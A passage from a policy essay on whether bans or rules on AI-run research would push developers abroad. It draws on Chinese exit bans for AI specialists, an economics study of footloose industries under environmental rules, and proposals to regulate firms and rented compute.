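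A small staff is easier to relocate, but also easier for a government to identify and hold. A government would have to hold 41 people to stop a laboratory that needs any ten of its 50 employees, and 1,001 to stop one that needs any 1,000 of its 2,000. But if a laboratory can't function without two particular people, holding either of them is enough.

The Chinese government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026. On September 15, it announced exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, it was telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg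 report relayed in Ukrainian by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

American officials usually can't hold executives this way without charging them with a crime, so they would probably rely on the threat of prosecution. Redwood Research suggests that if a company moved to an allied country, the US government could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting it off from particular American services, such as cloud computing.

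Such measures may make people leave sooner. Bloomberg expects that ambitious Chinese specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate. Gordon thinks founders may set up companies abroad from the start. A government that counted relocating companies would miss these companies, because they would never have been in the country.

### What economists found about footloose industries

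Economists have studied whether environmental rules drive factories abroad, and such moves may be a better comparison than the emigration of scientists. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) tried to explain why earlier studies had found that these rules had so little effect on trade. They suspected that averages hid the effect, because some industries are footloose, meaning they can move at low cost, while others can hardly move.

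They used data on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. For each industry and year, they measured environmental costs (spending on pollution control divided by the cost of materials) and net imports (imports minus exports, divided by the value of American shipments). In simplified form, they estimated:

net imports = *b* × environmental costs + controls

The controls account for tariffs, each industry's use of capital and skilled labour, lasting differences between industries, and changes that affected every industry in the same year. Across all industries, the estimate of *b* was 0.20, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

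Ederington and colleagues then let *b* vary with three obstacles to moving: the cost of shipping the product, the capital tied up in plants, and the benefit of being near other firms in the industry. The table compares industries that rank at the median on all three with those in the most and least mobile fifths.

| Industry | Rise in net imports if environmental costs rise by one percentage point | Elasticity |
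|---|---|---|
| Least mobile | 0.2 points | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.96 points | 0.2 |
| Most mobile | 1.5 points | 0.32 |

(The article's text calls these changes decreases, but its positive coefficients mean increases.)

The elasticity is the percentage change in net imports for each 1% change in environmental costs. A 10% rise in environmental costs is associated with a 3.2% rise in net imports in the most mobile industries and a 0.4% rise in the least mobile. Plant costs explain most of the difference, and were the only obstacle with a statistically significant effect when the model included all three obstacles.

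Ederington and colleagues also found that the most polluting industries tended to be the least able to relocate. Regulation seemed to have little effect on trade partly because its heaviest costs fell on these industries. The stem cell case may have misled people in a similar way, if they drew a general lesson about research from a field that depended on laboratories and skilled staff.

The obstacles to relocation affect AI-run research to different degrees. Its products are files, so shipping costs are close to zero. Being near other researchers may matter less as agents take over the practical help that colleagues used to give one another. Ederington and colleagues add that firms may stay near one another even when they would all gain by moving together, because no firm wants to go first. Scientists at separate universities have the same difficulty, but a company can move its whole research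 team at once.

Plant costs are the main reason to doubt that frontier AI research can relocate easily. Rahman's simulations imply a hardware cost of about $50,000 a chip, so 43,000 chips would cost more than $2 billion, not counting a building. Training frontier models is therefore like making cement or pulp, which have some of the highest plant costs in the factory data, while formal mathematics is more like book publishing, which has some of the lowest.

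Renting changes this comparison, because the data centre's owner pays for the plant and the developer can leave when the lease ends. A developer that rents could move quite easily, but only if enough spare capacity already exists abroad.

Whether a developer relocates also depends on how long it expects a restriction to last. Ederington and colleagues suggest that firms may not relocate to escape a difference in rules if they expect it to be temporary. Khanna's proposed ban would last only until safeguards and official approval were in place, so it would give a developer less reason to build abroad than Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence.

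Net imports can also rise because foreign firms expand, even if no American factory moves, so the results may partly reflect displacement. *Pollution Havens* (2022), published by Oxford's Smith School, notes that this and similar studies do not consider how and where American policy affects foreign production. The rules were also mild, with environmental costs averaging about 1% of materials costs. A ban gives a company a much stronger reason to leave than a small extra cost does, although Ederington and colleagues think their reasoning applies to any regulatory change.

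### Rules on funding, firms and compute

The historical comparison holds best for funding rules, which resemble the Bush policy. If the federal government refused to pay for AI-run research, some university laboratories would lose grants, but their work would stay legal and donors could replace part of the money. Frontier developers would have little reason to move.

Rules on firms are closer to the environmental rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute, focusing on their procedures instead of individual models. This would add costs without forbidding research, and the factory data suggest that companies with expensive plants would rarely leave over modest costs.

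A company might instead reorganise by moving its restricted work to a small foreign subsidiary. A threshold based on the number of employees would miss a laboratory run mostly by agents. A spending threshold would be harder to avoid if regulators added up the accounts of all related companies. Changing the company's legal seat may not help either. Gordon notes that TikTok set up its international headquarters in Singapore and still faced an American ban.

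Whether scientists would emigrate hardly matters for rules on compute. Heim and colleagues want companies that rent out computing power to keep records of large customers, check what those customers are doing and refuse service to any who break the rules. Providers already collect billing and hardware data that would probably let them distinguish a training run from the use of a finished model, and estimate how much compute the run took. But Heim and colleagues think such a scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it.

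The United States could make up for some of the missing cooperation by tracking exported chips. Redwood Research notes that the 2025 AI Action Plan includes plans to verify where AI chips are, and that Nvidia has built the technology to do it. Small jobs would still be hard to stop, but agents running on 16 rented chips could only test their ideas on small models.
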